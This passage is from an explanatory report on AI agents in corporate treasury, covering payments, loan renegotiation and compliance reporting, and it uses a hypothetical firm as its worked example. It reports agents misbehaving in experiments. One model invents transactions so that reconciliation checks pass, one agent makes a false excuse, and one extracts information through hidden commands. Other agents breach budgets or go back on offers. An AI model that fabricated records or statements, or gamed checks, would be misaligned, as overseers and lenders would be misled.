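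Some of the payments might not arrive until morning. Stripe's *How Faster Payments in the UK works* lists fraud checks, deliberate delays on the first payment to a new account, and smaller banks processing incoming payments in overnight batches as causes of delay. Three payments of exactly £1m at 2am to an account the subsidiary has never paid before could well set off a fraud check.

CHAPS is open from 06:00 to 18:00, Monday to Friday, so an instruction sent on Saturday night waits until Monday. The Bank of England plans to open it at 01:30 from September 2027, subject to final confirmation, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE consultation extending RTGS and CHAPS settlement hours* (2026). Banks won't have to send payments in the early hours, according to UK Finance's *Early morning settlement extension*, so Brackwell might see no change. The Bank of England's *Extending RTGS and CHAPS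 settlement hours* also seeks views on running CHAPS for 22 hours a day from Sunday to Friday, and nearly continuously in the longer term.

The euro area and the United States have their own instant payment systems. Even with instant payments, a company usually has to wait for office hours to draw on its revolving credit line or to reach someone at the bank who can trace a missing payment.

Overnight transfers are worth very little for repaying an overdraft. Santander calculates overdraft interest daily, so a transfer at 2am probably saves no more than one at 9am. A day's delay costs £575, and missing the cut-off on a Friday costs about £1,700. Overnight transfers are much more useful when a payment is about to fail. If the wages go out at 6am and a customer's money hasn't arrived, an agent can bring in £1m from a subsidiary at 3am.

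*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists 24-hour response as a benefit of such agents, but warns that a manipulated or misconfigured one can move real assets quickly. At 3am there may be nobody awake to stop it. Brackwell could reasonably let the agent make small rescue transfers between the company's own accounts at night and leave the overdraft repayment until the treasurer is at her desk.

### Sending and reconciling

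Just before sending, the agent should check the balances again, because a direct debit may have gone out since it made the plan. It then prepares the payments, each with its own reference, and passes them on for release.

Lost confirmations are a particular danger. Suppose the bank connection drops during the second of three £1m payments. If that payment went through and the agent sends it again, it will end up moving £4m instead of £3m and leave half the intended buffer. Before trying again, the agent should ask the bank for the payment's status, using its reference, and stop if it can't find out.

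An accepted instruction doesn't prove that the money has arrived for good. *Faster Payments System Principles* (2026), the official guide, lists returns among the system's payment types. The agent should treat a transfer as finished only when it appears on both companies' bank statements. It then records the loan and its interest terms in both sets of accounts and updates the forecast. If it skips the loan entry, the companies' accounts will be wrong even though the bank balances are right, and nobody may notice until the audit.

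### The BIS experiment

The best-known test of whether a language model can make such choices is a Bank for International Settlements experiment that the trade press presented as autonomous treasury. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) used the ordinary ChatGPT website to ask OpenAI's o3 model to act as a bank's cash manager. The experiment simulates a bank's liquidity during the day, not a company's. A bank that sets aside too little money has to delay payments to other banks, but it also pays for any extra money it sets aside and doesn't use.

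Aldasoro and Desai wrote three short scenarios and ran each ten times in a fresh session.

| Situation | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 available, two $1 payments waiting, a possible urgent $10 payment next | Hold back both small payments | 10 of 10 |
| $10 available, payments of $1 and $2 waiting, 90% chance of receiving $2, 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next | Send only the $1 | 9 of 10 |
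| Choose how much liquidity to buy in advance, given the costs of liquidity, delay and late borrowing | Buy $5 | 8 of 10 |

The last column measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that the model's answer about the $1 and $2 payments isn't fully optimal. If the expected $2 arrives, the bank could have sent the $2 payment and still had $10 for the urgent one. If it doesn't arrive, sending even $1 leaves the bank short. By sending only $1, the model took the same risk as sending $2 but cleared less of the queue.

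Buying $5 looks sensible, but the model's reasoning contains a mistake. It put the chance of needing expensive borrowing at 0.045%. The bank runs short if the urgent payment comes and either of two expected receipts, each 99% likely, fails to arrive. The chance of that is about 1.8%, roughly forty times the model's figure. Buying $5 still looks cheapest at those odds, but the explanation would have misled a treasurer who relied on it to judge the risk.

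Aldasoro and Desai also varied the chance of the urgent payment in the simplest scenario. The model held back both small payments in every run when the chance was 0.5% or higher, and in seven out of ten runs when it was 0.1%. They see this as a clear precautionary motive. It could equally mean that the model barely responds to probabilities, and because the prompt gave no cost for delay, the test doesn't show which explanation is right. A Brackwell agent that behaved this way might leave the overdraft in place for months because of a remote chance of a large bill.

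In a further test, an agent working without help filled in an online multiple-choice form about similar situations. It tended to ask for a person when, for example, a client who normally sent $1m to $5m ordered several transfers of $50m. Aldasoro and Desai report no score for this test, and they didn't compare the model with human cash managers or a fixed rule.

Aldasoro and Desai are fairly careful in interpreting their results. In their summary for SUERF, they describe an assistant whose proposals people carry out or override. In the working paper's abstract, they write that the agent "closely" replicates prudent practice, while in the journal version they call its recommendations "broadly consistent" with it. Newer models would probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes. But the prompts supplied the probabilities and put all the money in a single pool, whereas Brackwell's agent would have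 to estimate the probabilities itself and check which company owns the cash.

### An agent or a sweep

Aldasoro and Desai note that banks already use fixed rules for simple decisions about small, non-urgent payments. Brackwell could do the same with a sweep that leaves a set buffer in each subsidiary's account. Every afternoon, the bank would move any cash above the buffer to the main account, up to the amount overdrawn. With buffers that total £2m, the sweep would repay the same £3m as the agent and save the same £210,000 a year, and it would be more predictable.

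The agent's advantage therefore has to come from setting a better cash buffer. If it could safely release another £0.5m, it would save Brackwell a further £35,000 a year, minus the cost of running and checking it, but only while Brackwell still had an overdraft at 8% to repay.

A sweep is enough when the subsidiaries are wholly owned, use the same bank in the same country and have fairly regular cash flows, with an open overdraft to cover any shortfall. I expect this describes many mid-sized groups. An agent is more useful when the cash is spread over several banks and currencies, or when large one-off payments appear in contracts and emails before they reach the accounts.

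A company can also let the sweep move the money and limit the agent to raising a buffer or postponing a transfer. Deutsche Bank and Ant Digital Technologies propose a related design, in which fixed authorisation rules sit between the agent's reasoning and the payment. PYMNTS likewise argues that the obstacle is now less a machine's intelligence than its permission to act, meaning which accounts it may use and up to what amounts. With the sweep and agent combined this way, most of the agent's mistakes would cost Brackwell £575 a day or less in lost savings. But if the agent held back the £3m on the morning the big customer paid late, the main account would end the day £5.1m overdrawn, past its limit, with the cash still in the subsidiaries.

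## Renegotiating a loan

Brackwell can clear its overdraft by moving £3m between accounts, but it needs its lenders' agreement to change the interest rate, the repayment date or a covenant on the £65m it owes on its term loan and revolver. An agent can do most of the preparation and could write every email. It is much less clear that the agent should agree to the final terms, because the terms of a loan affect one another and the lenders keep their power over the company after signing.

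### Why borrowers and lenders renegotiate

A loan agreement limits what a company may do for several years, and nobody can foresee everything that will happen in that time. Brackwell may want to buy a competitor, sell a factory or pay a larger dividend, and its agreement may forbid all of these without the lenders' permission. Other banks may also start to charge less for loans.

The best-known figures come from *Renegotiation of financial contracts* (Roberts and Sufi, 2009), which covers 1,000 loan agreements that listed American companies signed with financial institutions between 1996 and 2005. Roberts and Sufi read each borrower's later regulatory filings and recorded the first change to the amount, interest rate or maturity before the loan fell due. Borrowers and lenders changed at least one of these terms in 75% of all the loans, over 90% of those longer than one year, and 96% of those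 longer than three years.

Those percentages leave out 147 loans whose outcome Roberts and Sufi couldn't observe, often because another company had bought the borrower. Even if nobody renegotiated any of those loans, the overall rate would still be 64.5%. The study also undercounts renegotiations because it ignores amendments that changed only a covenant and stops at the first renegotiation. In *The Role of Dynamic Renegotiation and Asymmetric Information in Financial Contracting*, Roberts finds that borrowers and lenders renegotiate a typical bank loan five times, or about every nine months.

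Renegotiation often changes a loan's terms substantially. The average loan in the 2009 sample was for $450m over 3.3 years, at 1.62 percentage points above a benchmark rate. The average change, up or down, was $193m in the amount, 2.1 years in the maturity and 0.64 percentage points in the rate. Fewer than 18% of the renegotiations were linked to a broken covenant or a missed payment. Most followed a change in the borrower's financial health, the credit markets or the cost of other financing.

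Those things matter because they determine whether the borrower can credibly threaten to leave. Most of these agreements carried no penalty for early repayment, so a company that had become a safer borrower could threaten to take its loan elsewhere. Lenders know that a company in trouble cannot do this.

Brackwell is smaller than these borrowers, whose median loan was $185m, but it is more like them than like a small firm. According to *Bargaining power and renegotiation of small private debt contracts*, loans to small and medium-sized firms generally contain no covenants, so there is less to renegotiate.

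### From the first warning to the signature

| Step | What the agent can do alone | What needs someone else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spot the need | Forecast leverage and watch market rates | |
| Read the agreement | Find the clauses and list the consents required | A lawyer checks the reading |
| Set aims and a walk-away point | Work out what each term is worth | The finance chief decides |
| Approach the lender | Draft the request and collect the figures | The treasurer sends it |
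| Exchange terms | Compare offers and draft replies | A person releases any message that contains a term |
| Obtain consent | Track votes and deadlines | Each lender's credit committee |
| Document | Compare drafts with the agreed terms | Lawyers on both sides |
| Sign | | Whoever holds signing powers |

An agent helps most by spotting the need to renegotiate. A treasurer may check the covenant once a quarter, when the compliance certificate is due. An agent can recalculate the forecast every night, and if it shows leverage reaching 3.2 in September, Brackwell can talk to its lenders in June.

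Reading the agreement is harder than searching it, because the clause that restricts dividends may depend on a definition 90 pages earlier, which a later amendment may have changed. The agent should also look for a pricing grid, a table that ties the interest rate to leverage. Roberts and Sufi found one in 73% of the agreements they studied. If Brackwell's agreement has one, the company may be able to get a lower rate by reducing its leverage, without renegotiating. Lawyers have begun to automate this kind of reading. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) reports that leading international law firms are working with legal AI companies on agents that review documents for leveraged finance, which is lending to companies that already carry a lot of debt.

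The walk-away point is the worst deal that is still better than no deal. If Brackwell is seeking a lower interest rate, it can refuse a poor offer because the loan simply continues as before. Failing to get a waiver is more serious, since Brackwell may then have to find a new lender within weeks or sell a factory. An agent can price these alternatives, but the finance chief and perhaps the board should decide how much risk to accept.

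The borrower usually approaches the lender first. The person who answers Brackwell's email can rarely approve the change herself. She asks for new forecasts, writes a paper on the company's credit and takes it to a credit committee, a group of senior staff who approve lending. The committee meets on fixed days and may send the paper back with questions.

If several banks share the loan, each of them does this separately. According to Roberts and Sufi, waivers and minor amendments in the United States usually need a simple majority, but a change to the interest rate, the maturity or the collateral often needs every lender's consent. British agreements commonly set the majority at two-thirds. Suppose four banks hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of Brackwell's facilities and vote in proportion to their shares. The two largest could together waive a broken covenant. A lower interest rate would probably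 need all four, so the smallest bank could block it even if an agent had already persuaded the largest.

This is why lenders rarely consent overnight. If three committees meet within ten days but the fourth meets every second Thursday and has a question, the answer takes about a month. An agent that replies in seconds shortens only the time the request spends with Brackwell. Still, Roberts and Sufi found that the number of lenders had little to do with whether a renegotiation took place.

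Once the lenders agree, the lawyers write the amendment. The agent can compare each draft with the agreed terms. This is tedious but worth doing, because a small change to the definition of EBITDA can undo a negotiated concession.

### The price of headroom

Suppose Brackwell asks for a lower margin, the part of the interest rate that lenders add to a benchmark. The lenders offer a cut of 0.20 percentage points. On £65m this saves £130,000 a year, or £260,000 over the two years left on the loans. The lenders charge an £85,000 amendment fee and the lawyers cost £40,000, so Brackwell gains £135,000 net. In return, the lenders want to lower the covenant maximum from 3.25 to 3.0.

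Brackwell's leverage is already 3.0, so it would have no headroom under the new limit. Paying the £125,000 in fees would raise net debt to £63.125m and leverage to 3.006, putting the company over that limit before it had saved any money.

A breach is expensive even if the lenders waive it. They might charge £210,000 for the waiver and add 0.30 percentage points to the margin, which would cost £390,000 over two years. Lawyers and advisers might charge another £150,000, bringing the total to £750,000. The £135,000 gain from the deal is 18% of that, so the deal is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a breach by less than 18 percentage points.

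Calculating how much it adds requires a forecast. Suppose net debt stays at £63m, the outcome depends on a single covenant test, and EBITDA at that test is normally distributed with a mean of £21m and a standard deviation of £1m.

| Covenant maximum in the new deal | Lowest EBITDA allowed | Chance of breach | Cost of the added risk | Value of the deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.25 (unchanged) | £19.4m | 5% | none | +£135,000 |
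| 3.15 | £20.0m | 16% | £79,000 | +£56,000 |
| 3.10 | £20.3m | 25% | £147,000 | −£12,000 |
| 3.00 | £21.0m | 50% | £335,000 | −£200,000 |

Brackwell should refuse 3.0, but it could offer 3.15, or keep 3.25 and offer the lenders monthly accounts instead. The case for refusing doesn't depend much on the assumed standard deviation, because with a forecast centred on £21m, the chance of breaking a covenant of 3.0 is 50% whatever the deviation. The deal could pay only if Brackwell already had a 32% chance of breaking the existing covenant, and a company with that much risk should be asking for more headroom.

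Brackwell can use the same calculation to value extra headroom. On these figures, raising the maximum from 3.25 to 3.5 would be worth about £39,000, or about £107,000 if the standard deviation were £2m.

The estimates of the breach cost and the saving could both be wrong. The £750,000 figure holds only if the lenders cooperate, but a breach typically lets them demand early repayment and cancel the undrawn part of the revolver. A 5% chance of this costing Brackwell £5m would raise the expected cost of a breach to £1m and lower the threshold to 13.5 points. If Brackwell repaid the £20m it has drawn on the revolver, the net gain would fall to £55,000. Recovering the fees takes about eleven and a half months of lower interest, longer than the nine months that Roberts found between typical renegotiations, although a later deal might well keep the lower margin.

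An agent told to cut interest costs would miss all of this. It would accept the 3.0 covenant and report a saving of £260,000, having followed its instructions exactly. A more capable model might point out the problem, but the company shouldn't rely on that. It should include the cost of a breach in the agent's goal and require a person to approve any change to a covenant.

### Experiments with negotiating agents

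In most published experiments, language models bargain over goods, rents and salaries, not loans. These experiments still give evidence on whether an agent keeps to its limits, which matters as much to Brackwell as to a car buyer.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell electronics, vehicles and property. They sampled 50 products from a set of 100 real ones they had compiled, and gave the buyer one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. They told the buyer to get the lowest price and reject anything over budget, and told the seller not to sell below cost. Each pair could negotiate for up to 30 rounds.

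The worst model, the small Qwen2.5-7B, went over budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices overall but still exceeded its budget in 2.7% of cases. Buyers went over budget only when the budget was below the retail price, often when no acceptable deal existed and the agent should have walked away. Brackwell's agent would be in that position if the lenders insisted on 3.0.

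Buyer agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price below their limit, and their discounts were up to nine percentage points smaller than those of buyers with tight budgets. Some told the seller their budget when asked, despite an instruction not to reveal it unless necessary, and then paid more than the retail price. An agent that knows Brackwell could accept 3.15 might therefore settle at 3.15 when the lenders would have agreed to 3.20. Some agents also kept haggling after the seller had named a final price, until the rounds ran out.

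Newer models keep to their limits much better. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the strongest group in none. This is encouraging, but Liang and Xu gave the models the formulas for their profits. An agent negotiating a loan has no such formula. If Brackwell's agent doesn't know what a breach costs, it can accept a losing deal even if its arithmetic is correct.

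A good negotiator concedes loan terms that matter less to its own side in return for terms that matter more. Models seem to be poor at this. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce study, found that agents worked out the other side's preferences accurately but didn't reliably use them to get a better deal. The opening offers largely determined where the talks ended. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession made individual moves look more strategic but didn't make the final agreements more efficient. If the lenders open with 3.0, Brackwell's agent may spend its effort moving them to 3.05, when it could offer monthly accounts and leave the covenant alone.

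The largest experiment, reported in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), compared instructions rather than models. It was an MIT-led international competition in which 253 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents, all using the same small model, GPT-4o-mini. Each agent negotiated with every other over a lease, a job offer and the sale of a chair, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. A later version of the study, which Liang and Xu cite, has 182,812. Friendly agents reached agreement more often but got a smaller share of the value when they did, while assertive agents got a larger share. Friendly agents still earned more overall in the lease and job negotiations, because a failed negotiation earns nothing.

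The best all-round agent was instructed to prepare by defining its role, ranking its aims, setting a walk-away price, assessing the other side and choosing a strategy. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for the value it claimed and the 97th for how its opponents felt afterwards. Such preparation is standard advice for human negotiators and is easy to add to a prompt.

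A bad deal may also be hard to recognise afterwards. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded the real belongings of 69 employees and made 186 deals without anyone approving them. In parallel runs, Anthropic secretly assigned a weaker model to represent some employees. The stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average, when the median price was $12. In one case, it sold a broken bicycle for $65, while the weaker model sold it for $38. But employees rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them. Brackwell's treasurer would be wise to judge her agent against a quote from another bank, because her own impression of the deal may be unreliable.

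*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhu) used cases from business-school negotiation courses and found that a representative leading model matched or beat trained students. Students aren't experienced loan negotiators, but many companies of Brackwell's size don't have one either.

### Bargaining over goods and borrowing for years

The skills these experiments test, such as preparing, comparing offers and keeping to a limit, should carry over fairly well to loans. The evidence on tactics probably doesn't carry over, because a seller of chairs never needs to deal with the buyer again, while Brackwell reports to its lenders every quarter and may need a waiver from them next year.

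In Vaccaro and colleagues' competition, the agent that claimed the most value did it by tricking its opponents into revealing their positions, and it ranked in the bottom 4% for how those opponents felt about the negotiation. The study covers single encounters, so opponents had no later chance to retaliate. If similar pressure cut Brackwell's margin by another 0.05 percentage points, it would save £32,500 a year. It would take 23 years of those savings to cover the cost of one breach that an annoyed lender handled strictly.

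*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) lists as an advantage for research that an agent starts each negotiation unaffected by the last one. In a lending relationship, this is a drawback. The bank's manager remembers that Brackwell promised in March to sell a warehouse by September, but an agent without that history may ask for new money in October without mentioning the warehouse. The company can fix much of this by giving the agent a record of past promises, letters and calls, although the record won't include informal conversations, such as those over lunch.

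Walking away would also hurt Brackwell more than it hurts an agent in the experiments, which loses only the deal it rejects. Brackwell would have to find another lender, which can take months and means showing its accounts to banks that don't know it. And unlike the value of a chair, which is known when the sale closes, the value of a covenant depends on future earnings, so a negotiator can look successful for a year before the harm appears.

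For these reasons, a good score in a bargaining experiment is weak evidence that an agent should negotiate a loan alone, but better evidence for letting it prepare the company's case and rehearse it against another model playing the bank.

### What the agent tells the lender

If Brackwell's agent asks the bank how long a waiver takes, the bank will guess that Brackwell is in difficulty. Roberts and Sufi note that worsening performance often leads to higher interest rates and less credit, even without a breach. The treasurer may still want to ask early, but she should decide when to have that conversation. An agent could start it by accident with a routine question sent overnight.

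Brackwell doesn't have to tell the bank its walk-away point or how badly it wants the deal, but it usually must report a breach promptly and provide the accounts and forecasts listed in the agreement. An agent told simply to keep weaknesses confidential might withhold something the agreement requires, while one told simply to be open might send the bank an internal forecast showing a 25% chance of breach. Giving the agent a list of what the company must disclose, drawn from the agreement and checked by a lawyer, is safer than either instruction.

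It is best to keep the company's walk-away point from the agent that writes to the bank, so that the agent can't reveal it. In Zhu and colleagues' study, buyer agents revealed their budgets when the seller asked, and in Vaccaro and colleagues' study, one agent extracted such information from others through commands hidden in its messages. The treasurer can instead approve one offer at a time, and ordinary code can check each draft against the company's limits before it is sent.

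False statements are a more serious danger than leaks. In Project Deal, an agent arranging a visit with a colleague's dog falsely said it had replied slowly because it was moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects the model was playing the part of a human online. Nobody minded, but if Brackwell's agent invented a competing offer from another bank because negotiators often mention one, the company would have lied to its lender. Loan agreements commonly treat a materially false statement as a default, which may let the lenders demand repayment even if Brackwell has met every covenant. Every factual claim in the agent's messages should therefore link to a document, such as the other bank's letter for a claim about a competing offer.

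An agent can also commit the company by being agreeable. "We're comfortable with 3.0 if you can do 0.20" reads as an acceptance. Even if a court wouldn't hold Brackwell to it, the bank will take the terms to its credit committee, and Brackwell will look unreliable if it then withdraws.

Withdrawals of this kind may be common. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) compares a small language model with a fixed pricing rule in 2,475 simulated negotiations over freight rates. The model went back on an earlier offer 2.64 times per negotiation, and the rule never did. The researchers deliberately gave the model no instruction against this, so adding one would presumably help. A fixed rule in code would prevent it altogether. For example, once the agent has offered 3.15, the software would block any message with a less generous figure until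 a person intervenes.

It is worth adding a standard line to every message saying that nothing is agreed until both sides sign, but it won't repair the bank's impression. Under the stronger safeguard in the table above, the agent may arrange meetings, send documents from the approved list and answer questions about them, while a person releases anything that contains a proposed term.

### Agents on the lender's side

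Banks are adopting agents too, mainly to analyse borrowers. McKinsey's *The future is agentic* describes a financial institution where agents draft assessments of corporate clients' financial risk and flag missing information or departures from policy. A credit officer reviews and edits each draft before anyone can approve it. McKinsey, which advises banks on such projects, reports that the system halved the analysis time.

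Deutsche Bank's chief risk officer, Marcus Chromik, told McKinsey that clients no longer wait weeks for a decision. If that spreads, Brackwell's renegotiation could take two weeks instead of a month. It is unlikely to happen overnight, because McKinsey expects the most complex and risky cases to stay mostly manual, and changing a covenant for a company with almost no headroom is not a simple case. Faster analysis at one bank also wouldn't speed up the decision at another whose committee meets every second Thursday.

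More immediately, the bank will read everything. Software that checks documents for consistency will probably notice that the EBITDA in Brackwell's request differs by £0.4m from the figure in last quarter's certificate, which a busy credit officer might miss. Brackwell should run the same comparison before it sends anything, and its own agent is well suited to the job.

If lenders also let agents bargain, the choice of model could affect the price. When Liang and Xu matched leading models from different companies, swapping the buyer and seller roles moved 7 to 18 percentage points of the gains from one side to the other. The more capable model didn't always win. Alibaba's strongest model was the weakest seller against other companies' models, so Brackwell couldn't protect itself just by buying the most advanced agent.

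### Centalion's agent

The closest example in use is at Centalion, the Geneva commodity trader formerly called Gunvor. In October 2026 it announced an agent that prepares trade finance instruments, such as bank guarantees, in which a bank promises to pay a trader's supplier if the trader doesn't. According to Business News This Week's *Centalion and Komgo Bring Agentic AI into Live Treasury Operations* (2026), a treasury employee types an instruction in ordinary language. The agent then applies the company's rules for the relevant credit facility and prepares the transaction on a platform run by Komgo, a trade finance software company that Centalion has used for more than five years.

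Centalion reports that processing time has fallen by about 55% for new instruments and about 80% for amendments. Every transaction still goes to a treasury employee for approval (PYMNTS, *AI Agent Cuts Centalion’s Trade Finance Amendment Time 80%*, 2026). The agent works on one facility so far. Centalion expects to free more than 60 working days a year, about a quarter of one employee's time, once the agent covers all its trade finance.

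These figures come from a joint press release by the company using the software and its supplier, which gives no error rate or original processing times. An 80% cut could mean ten minutes instead of fifty, or one day instead of five. An agent plausibly saves a lot of time here, because much of the work is copying details between systems and following up on requests.

But amending a guarantee is a much smaller task than renegotiating a loan. If a shipment grows, the trader may need to request a larger guarantee under a facility whose price, limits and covenants people have already negotiated. Brackwell's equivalent would be a request to draw £2m on its revolver. An agent could check the undrawn amount, test the effect on leverage, fill in the form and leave it for the treasurer to release.

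## Preparing and filing compliance reports

For an agent, preparing a compliance report is similar to filling in a drawing request and leaving it for the treasurer to release, except that lenders or the authorities act on the information the report gives about the company. According to EY, treasury teams typically spend three to five days a month preparing board packs, audit schedules and regulatory reports, mostly by copying figures from spreadsheets into templates. EY therefore recommends reporting as one of the first jobs to automate. Working out which figure the loan agreement or the law requires is harder than copying it into a template.

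### The reports a treasury owes

| Report | Who owes it | When | Who signs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compliance certificate | The borrower, under its loan agreement | Usually each quarter, with the accounts | Usually one or two directors |
| Derivative trade report (UK) | Both parties to the trade, though a bank often reports for both | By the end of the next working day | Nobody |
| Payment-practices report (UK) | Each large company separately | Within 30 days of the end of each reporting period, usually a half-year | A named director approves it |
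| Foreign account report (US) | American companies and residents with more than $10,000 in foreign accounts | 15 April, with an automatic extension to 15 October | The filer, or an officer if the filer is a company |

Brackwell's contract with its lenders sets the rules for the compliance certificate. The example below assumes that Brackwell has 45 days from the end of the quarter to submit the certificate and that two directors must sign it.

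Brackwell would owe a derivative trade report if, for example, it agreed a swap with its bank to fix the interest rate on its term loan. Under UK EMIR, the British law on derivatives reporting, a British bank is responsible for reporting both sides of such a swap when its customer is a non-financial company that trades only modest amounts. Brackwell must still give the bank any details the bank can't be expected to have.

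The American report would matter if Brackwell had a US subsidiary with accounts in other countries. The $10,000 threshold applies to the combined balance of all the subsidiary's foreign accounts at any time in the year, so an agent that looked at each account's balance on 31 December could wrongly conclude that no report was due. Some countries also require companies to report borrowing from abroad, which can include loans within a group. An agent that clears the overdraft with a loan from a foreign subsidiary may therefore create a new filing duty.

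The payment-practices report shows the public how quickly a company pays its suppliers. Under *Duty to report*, the British government's guidance, a company must file if it exceeded at least two of three thresholds on its last two balance sheet dates: £54m of turnover, £27m of total assets and 250 employees. A parent has to file only if both its own figures and the group's meet this test. Brackwell's receipts of about £20m a month put the group well above the turnover threshold. The agent still has to test the parent and each subsidiary separately, because one report for the whole group doesn't satisfy the duty.

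### From the calendar to the correction

The agent's first job is to keep a calendar of each company's deadlines. The calendar should also show when signatories are away, because a finished certificate can still miss its day 45 deadline if one of the two directors who must sign it is unavailable.

For each report, the agent extracts the figures from the ledgers and bank statements and saves a dated copy, so that a late invoice doesn't change the total after someone has reviewed it.

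The agent then matches each figure to its legal definition, because a number that is correct in the company's own system can be wrong in the report. For example, the payment-practices report must include the average time to pay. By law, this time starts on the day the company receives an invoice, even if nobody has entered it in the accounting software. In one example in *Duty to report*, an invoice arrives by email on 1 January and goes through a 20-point approval process that lasts until 29 June. The accounts department then pays it in 30 days. The company must report 210 days, but an agent that took its dates from the accounting software could report 30. The time to pay ends only when the supplier receives the money. In another example, the company pays a processing firm on day 30, but the supplier isn't paid until day 90, so the company must report 90 days.

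Ordinary code should calculate the figures. The agent assembles an evidence file that links each figure to its source entries, the clause that defines it and the corresponding figure in the previous report, and explains any large change. A person reviews the file, checking only a sample if it is long, and the directors sign the report.

The agent can do all the work up to the evidence file overnight. If it makes a mistake, someone can delete the draft in the morning and start again.

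Submission can't be undone in the same way. Once Brackwell sends its certificate, the lenders may use it to set the interest rate. Once Brackwell publishes its payment-practices report, anyone can read it. A company that knowingly or recklessly publishes a false figure commits an offence, and the person responsible may too. Uploading the report takes only a few minutes, so having an agent file it at night saves almost no time. It makes more sense to keep the filing login from the agent and have the agent check in the morning that the report was accepted. Derivative trade reports are an exception because they are standard messages with a next-day deadline and no signature, and software already sends them in bulk.

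If someone finds an error in a certificate after submission, the company should send the lenders a corrected version and explain the change. An agent might instead use the right figure in the next certificate without mentioning the error, which would leave the lenders with a false certificate and an unexplained jump between quarters. The company should also keep the original, since it may later need to show what it knew when it signed.

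### The £3m of one-off costs

Brackwell's agent calculated EBITDA of £21m by adding back £3m of one-off costs, such as redundancy payments, to £18m of ordinary earnings. The loan agreement allows Brackwell to add back one-off costs only up to 10% of EBITDA before the add-backs, which is £1.8m.

| | Agent's calculation | Loan agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EBITDA before add-backs | £18m | £18m |
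| One-off costs added back | £3m | £1.8m |
| EBITDA | £21m | £19.8m |
| Net debt | £63m | £63m |
| Leverage | 3.0 | 3.18 |
| Fall in EBITDA that would take leverage to 3.25 | 7.7% | 2.1% |
| Extra net debt that would take leverage to 3.25 | £5.25m | £1.35m |

The mistake matters even though Brackwell still meets its covenant, because the company now has only £415,000 of EBITDA to spare instead of about £1.6m. Borrowing £2m to buy a machine, which looked safe on the agent's figures, would break the covenant. The forecast in the loan example is also too optimistic. It centred EBITDA on £21m, which gave a 5% chance of a breach. Centring it on £19.8m, with the same standard deviation, raises that chance to about 34%.

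Brackwell may also be paying too little interest. Suppose its agreement has a pricing grid that adds 0.25 percentage points to the margin when leverage is above 3.0. Brackwell pays the lower rate because it reported 3.0, but at 3.18 it owes the higher one. The difference on £65m is £162,500 a year, or about £40,600 for each quarter that the false certificate covers. The lenders could ask for the shortfall plus further interest, and they might also treat the false certificate as a default.

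The wording of the cap also matters, because some agreements set it as a percentage of EBITDA after the add-backs. At 10%, that would let Brackwell add back £2m, a tenth of £20m, and leverage would be 3.15. An agent that had read many loan agreements could easily assume the more common version without checking this agreement. The agent also needs to check the definition of net debt. If the agreement let Brackwell subtract only cash held by the parent, the £5m in the subsidiaries wouldn't count, leverage would be 3.43 and Brackwell would already have broken the covenant.

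The best safeguard is to interpret the loan agreement's definitions once instead of every quarter, though this leaves the agent with less to do. A lawyer and the finance chief can agree on a list of permitted add-backs and write the cap on them into code. Each quarter, the agent proposes which new costs belong on the list, and the code applies the cap. If the lenders amend the agreement, the lawyer checks the code again.

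### AccountingBench

The certificate also depends on the underlying accounts. In AccountingBench (2025), Penrose Labs, a team of AI researchers in New York, tested whether language models could keep such accounts. They gave the models a year of financial data from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue and had them close the books each month. Closing the books means making a period's records agree with the bank statements and with what customers owe the company and what it owes its suppliers. Penrose compared the results with a certified accountant's.

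After one month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025). The difference later grew to more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. Some models couldn't close the books for even the first month.

If Brackwell's true net debt were just 1% higher than £63m and its true EBITDA 1% lower than £19.8m, its leverage would be 3.246, barely within the covenant.

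The errors grew because each month's books start from the previous month's. The models sometimes recorded transactions before they understood the source data, then had trouble correcting the mistakes. Eventually they stopped making corrections, which added more errors. Lee's *AI In Accounting*, an accounting firm's summary of the test, adds that the models had trouble with revenue received in advance and with costs that belong to a different period from the payment. They tended to record both when the cash moved.

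That habit could hide a breach at Brackwell. Suppose a customer pays Brackwell a £0.5m deposit for goods due next year, and the agent counts it as this year's earnings. The correct earnings before add-backs are £17.5m, not £18m. The cap on add-backs falls to £1.75m, so EBITDA is £19.25m and leverage is 3.27, above the limit.

Penrose required the books to pass reconciliation checks, but models with badly wrong books still passed. According to passages of Penrose's report quoted in a discussion on frontpage, a model could invent transactions or pull in unrelated ones to make the totals agree. The models' instructions explicitly forbade this. Poor mental arithmetic is a weak explanation for the errors, because the models could write their own Python tools.

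AccountingBench tested models from mid-2025 on one company, so its 15% is out of date as an estimate of how far today's models would drift. The way the errors built up is still relevant, because Brackwell's agent would also start each quarter from figures it had produced itself.

### Newer tests

The closest successor is *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), from Mercor, a company that builds tests for AI models, and Ramp, which sells an accounting agent. Accounting experts wrote 160 month-end tasks set in ten fictional companies. The models had to reconcile accounts, post transactions, explain variances and calculate costs a company had incurred but not yet paid. Each task had about 14 pass-or-fail criteria, and nine models attempted every task eight times.

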